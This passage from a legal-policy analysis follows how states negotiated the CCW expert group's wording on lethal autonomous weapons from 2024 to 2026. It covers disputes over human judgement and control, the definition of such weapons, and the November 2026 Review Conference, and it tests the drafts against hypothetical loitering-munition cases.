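This is a good argument for applying the restriction to any weapon that searches for a long time without supervision. The restriction does not prevent misidentification, since a munition limited to military radars can still mistake a civilian transmitter for one. It would also rule out some attacks that IHL permits. A force could no longer send an autonomous weapon against civilian lorries carrying ammunition, even in an area where every lorry was carrying it. The ICRC openly says that it wants rules additional to existing IHL. Israel told the September session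 that existing IHL is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, and a government that holds this view has no reason to accept the restriction. The restriction would not rule out Case C, because air-defence radars are military by nature.

The same working paper proposed banning weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profiles otherwise represent people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at significant risk. The ban would fill the gap that Acheson found in the 2023 list.

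The dispute over "when necessary" returned in different wording at the September session. Israel called the measures practical tools for particular circumstances, and wanted the list to open with "can include, where appropriate". Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC, which spoke before both, had said that every autonomous weapon required all the measures, even if the details varied. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that the word "can" only required users to be able to impose the limits. Bangladesh feared that the same word would make the safeguards optional. Norway thought the Chair's opening sentence clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That is probably why the sentence could survive, and why each side could keep its own interpretation.

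When in den Bosch outlined the changes in his 3 September draft, according to another United Nations transcript, he mentioned neither the number of engagements nor the restriction by nature. So it seems that neither came back, although several delegations had asked for them. A measure on changes to the weapon's mission parameters was still in the text on the evening of adoption. The earlier wording allowed such changes only if a human made or authorised them, while Israel had wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said for the record that it understood the measure to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, the munition in case C may choose its own radar, but it may not add a new kind of emitter to its library or extend its own search area.

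## The rolling text of 2024: "context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The 2023 report described the purpose of limits on targets, time and area as "control", without specifying whose. In den Bosch tried to fill this gap in the first rolling text, dated 26 July 2024, which appears in full in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024). He used a different phrase in each of three places. The definition of LAWS contained "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". The list of duties required states to ensure that the weapons operate with "appropriate control and human judgment" across their life cycle. A separate line prohibited weapons that operate without "appropriate control or human judgement".

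The duty and the ban do not quite match. A state fails in the duty if either control or judgement is missing, whereas "without control or judgement" most naturally describes a weapon that lacks both. If a weapon had many technical controls but nobody exercised any judgement about it, the state would breach the duty, but the ban would not cover the weapon. In den Bosch probably did not intend this.

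In the definition, the phrase closed a loophole by extending LAWS to weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. Suppose that in case C, where the crew has located no radar, an operator has to confirm each dive and confirms every prompt within a second. The operator formally approves each dive, but the munition would still count as a LAWS under the July sentence because the operator contributes almost nothing to the decision. At the August session, some delegations wanted to keep the sentence for this reason, while others found "nominal" open to different interpretations. *Chair's summary* (in den Bosch, 2024) records that the chair left the sentence out of the version he circulated at the end of the session, though not everyone agreed. The December 2025 definition has no equivalent.

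Delegations also argued over the word "human". Many wanted it before "control", but others replied that "control" alone was the existing consensus. The November 2024 drafts added the word. According to Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, the standard was now "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and the rules combined a prohibition with a duty to ensure such control and judgement.

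In 2025 "judgement" moved ahead of "control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper by the Chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the draft of 18 December used the same order. Pakistan later defended this order, arguing that people first judge what the law requires and then use control to carry out that judgement.

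More importantly, the December draft weakened the standard by no longer prohibiting weapons that lack such judgement and control. It still prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, but the rule now used "limited" in place of the July 2024 version's "controlled". In den Bosch also moved the standard from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS, as Reaching Critical Will explained. The move suggested that the standard adds to existing law, which several governments later denied.

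| Version | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, rules | "appropriate control and human judgment" | States "must" ensure it; a ban on weapons without it |
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | A duty and a prohibition |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "is needed"; states "should ensure" it; no ban on weapons without it |
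| Chair's suggestions, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | "are needed" |

### What "context-appropriate" gave each side

The compound phrase joined "human" to "control", as supporters of "meaningful human control" wanted, and implied that some human control is necessary in every context. Article 36 treated the July wording as another way of saying "meaningful human control". The phrase also gave critics a standard that a launch could fail to meet. If a crew sends the munition into a crowded area with no way to call it off, a critic can say that the control was not appropriate to that context. Principle (c) of 2019 gave critics a weaker basis for objecting, because under it states were only asked to consider factors.

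Governments that rejected a fixed standard got "context-appropriate", which works like "appropriate" in the American directive. The level of control can fall as far as the circumstances justify, so it may be much lower over an empty desert.

The phrase does not specify who decides what a context requires. Delegations were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later, Canada answered that human judgement determines how much control an attack needs and what form that control takes. Russia told the preparatory committee for the Review Conference that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that each state should choose its forms and methods, according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations. If Russia is right, a state could hardly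 ever breach the standard by its own assessment.

### "Control and human judgement"

The draft final report of July 2026 kept "human judgement and control". Norway noted that the draft made clear this does not necessarily mean constant direct human control. Then In den Bosch suggested "control and human judgment", which is the wording of the July 2024 duty without "appropriate". Context moved to its own paragraph, which has the same two factors as principle (c), namely the operational context and the weapon as a whole.

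The reversal matters because "human" now qualifies only "judgment". An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) records much of the debate. Israel supported the change because it thought "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could lead readers to infer ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. In its view, people can exercise judgement through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate.

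The United Kingdom saw control as a wider system, in which armed forces control their weapons partly through people and partly through the governance of the equipment itself. On this view, the judgement that the law requires must stay human, and measures of control then put it into effect. This describes fairly well how a military organisation works. Pakistan objected that only people can exercise control, since they set the boundary, the time limit and the target profile, and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. It feared that the word "control" on its own would suggest that a machine could control itself.

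The next sentence of the Chair's suggestion partly met this objection. Under it, human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will comply with IHL. Greece and Canada both preferred the old order. Greece could accept the new one because this sentence made clear that humans exercise the control, and Canada made keeping the sentence a condition of its support. Canada understood control as direct or indirect action that people may take before or during an attack. Bangladesh warned that "indirectly" should not reduce human involvement to something remote or merely procedural, and Nigeria had a similar worry about nominal involvement.

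States disagreed over whether the proviso required too much or too little. Israel thought it might require a human determination in each specific use, which it said IHL does not demand, and wanted to require only that the use comply with the law. Norway thought the proviso required too little, since it seemed to make a determination before activation sufficient. Norway said this is sometimes enough, but the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan added that a commander could satisfy the sentence by judging in good faith that an attack will be lawful, regardless of their ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

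Ireland proposed instead that humans retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore took this to mean constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the wording only requires people to be able to apply a judgement when the law requires them to make it. Norway's argument is more convincing. Its own wording, which built on Ireland's, expressly ruled out any implication of constant direct control, and if the law requires no new judgement in the last few seconds, the wording doesn't require one either.

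The ICRC also accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In the ICRC's view, existing law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. By this test, the crew in case C must be able to anticipate and limit what the munition will hit, which it might do by restricting the munition to a small area and a short search.

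The delegations were closer than their choice of nouns suggests. Almost no delegation asked for a person to control the weapon throughout its flight. They disagreed about whether a sound judgement at launch is enough. Suppose a civilian convoy enters the search area in case C after forty minutes. Under Israel's approach, the crew has done what is required if it planned properly and the attack is lawful. Under Norway's, the crew must be able to act on any reassessment the law then requires, for example by calling off the munition. Neither approach requires the crew to approve the particular radar.

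According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated hours before the group adopted the report that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. It also understood every "must" in the text as reflecting obligations a state already has, which for Türkiye do not include those of Additional Protocol I. The following week, in den Bosch presented the adopted element as a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. Both descriptions can be true, because a requirement that only restates existing duties is still a requirement, but its effect then depends entirely on the verification duty.

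### Which weapons the standard covers

The rules for LAWS apply only to weapons that the characterization covers. The July 2024 version covered a weapon that "can select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator". By November the draft covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Because of the "and/or", the November version would arguably have covered case A, where the crew has selected one radar but the munition still has to identify it by its signal before diving.

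To meet the definition in the December 2025 rolling text, a weapon had to be able to identify, select and engage a target. According to Reaching Critical Will, some delegations feared that "identify" would narrow the definition, so in den Bosch added that a weapon still meets it even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Without this addition, a government could have argued that the weapon in case C fell outside the definition because the people who compiled the signature library had already identified the target. The addition puts case C firmly within the definition, but it does not settle cases A and B, where the crew chose the radars themselves.

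The June 2026 draft dealt with those cases by excluding a weapon when the personnel responsible determine the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch, the Chair, proposed on 31 August to write "specific group of targets". Panama, Colombia, Bangladesh and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Bangladesh argued that the Chair's version could let a weapon pick individual targets within a broader category, and that human control should extend to determining the specific targets. This comes close to a demand for individual approval. In den Bosch replied that he had chosen the word order deliberately, because the alternative would treat each member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" superfluous. Mexico proposed to drop "group" altogether.

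On 4 September, before adoption, he recorded how the expert group had understood the phrase. A specific group is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. Specifying a class of targets within which the weapon determines which objects to engage does not exclude the weapon from the definition. No delegation contested this at that meeting.

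This confirms that cases A and B fall outside the definition and case C falls inside it. The battery that the crew knows to be somewhere in the 400 square kilometres is still difficult to classify, but it probably belongs inside. The crew has identified a formation, but the munition cannot distinguish that battery's radars from any other hostile radar with the same signature, so in practice it selects from a class.

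A specific group may also be large. If a crew identifies a column of thirty vehicles and lets a weapon choose among them, the weapon apparently falls outside the definition even though nobody has looked at every vehicle. IHL would still protect an ambulance travelling in the column, but the additional measures for LAWS would not apply to the attack, so Bangladesh's objection was a good one.

Ireland and Brazil raised a different problem, that a human's choice of target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. In den Bosch responded on 31 August by adding the moment of engagement to the exclusion, because he had in mind weapons that lie dormant for long periods. Read literally, the exclusion would then no longer cover case A. The crew has chosen the radar, but the munition may circle for up to two hours until the radar transmits, so the crew has not determined when it will strike.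 On 4 September, In den Bosch explained the exclusion only in terms of who determines the target.

The opening of paragraph 25, as the expert group adopted it, covers weapons and components "operating together" if they can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and the human operator does not intervene. Panama had objected to a reference to lethal force, asking what it would mean for a civilian who loses a limb. In den Bosch recorded that the phrase "is capable of" also applies to how the target is engaged. A munition that destroys an unmanned radar and kills nobody is therefore still covered if it could have killed.

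Capability also widens the definition in less obvious ways. Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that a sensor in a network might count as part of a LAWS merely because it could contribute to selecting a target. He thinks the earlier drafts required a tighter link with the words "functionally integrated", though in den Bosch maintained that the new words mean the same. If a reconnaissance drone finds a radar and passes its position directly to the munition, the two select the target together, and the crew has still approved only a class of target.

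### Do the rules assume class approval?

One might quickly conclude from the exclusion that the rules for LAWS assume class approval and do not require individual approval. If a human has chosen the specific target, the weapon is not a LAWS, so the rules must concern attacks in which nobody has chosen it. On this reading, a rule requiring individual approval would defeat itself, because any crew that complied would no longer be using a LAWS.

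This is mostly right. The drafts regulate the use of LAWS instead of banning it outright, which implies that some attacks with these weapons can be lawful. On the Chair's reading, those include attacks in which a human approves a class of targets and the weapon finds the specific target.

But the argument depends on applying the exclusion attack by attack, while the definition is based on what a weapon is capable of. The munition in case A is capable of everything it does in case C. If it remains a LAWS in every use, only some uses of LAWS involve individual approval, and a rule requiring that approval would make sense. The same is true if the crew must also determine the moment of engagement. Applying the exclusion to each attack is the better reading, because the exclusion refers to what personnel determine when they plan or carry out an attack, and would otherwise exclude very little.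 Still, in den Bosch also insisted that delegations read the whole paragraph as a package based on capability.

Neither the July 2024 draft nor the December 2025 draft requires a human to approve each target. Both limit the types of targets, which leaves room for a human to approve a class of targets. In September 2026 the Chair's suggestions allowed indirect control. Even Norway and Pakistan, who wanted more than a determination at launch, asked for a capacity to act on human judgement rather than approval of every strike.

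Class approval may not always be enough. The rules also require compliance with IHL, and if a crew could feasibly locate the radar before launch, the verification duty may require the crew to do so. A weapon is also not lawful merely because it falls outside the definition. In case A, a crew that has chosen the wrong building is outside the rules for LAWS but may still have broken the law.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

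The CCW parties took up the report at the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But decisions required consensus, and the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with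 minimal consensus*). Instead, they gave the expert group two more years, until 2028, to continue drafting and to recommend whether the result should be legally binding (日本時事新聞 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*).
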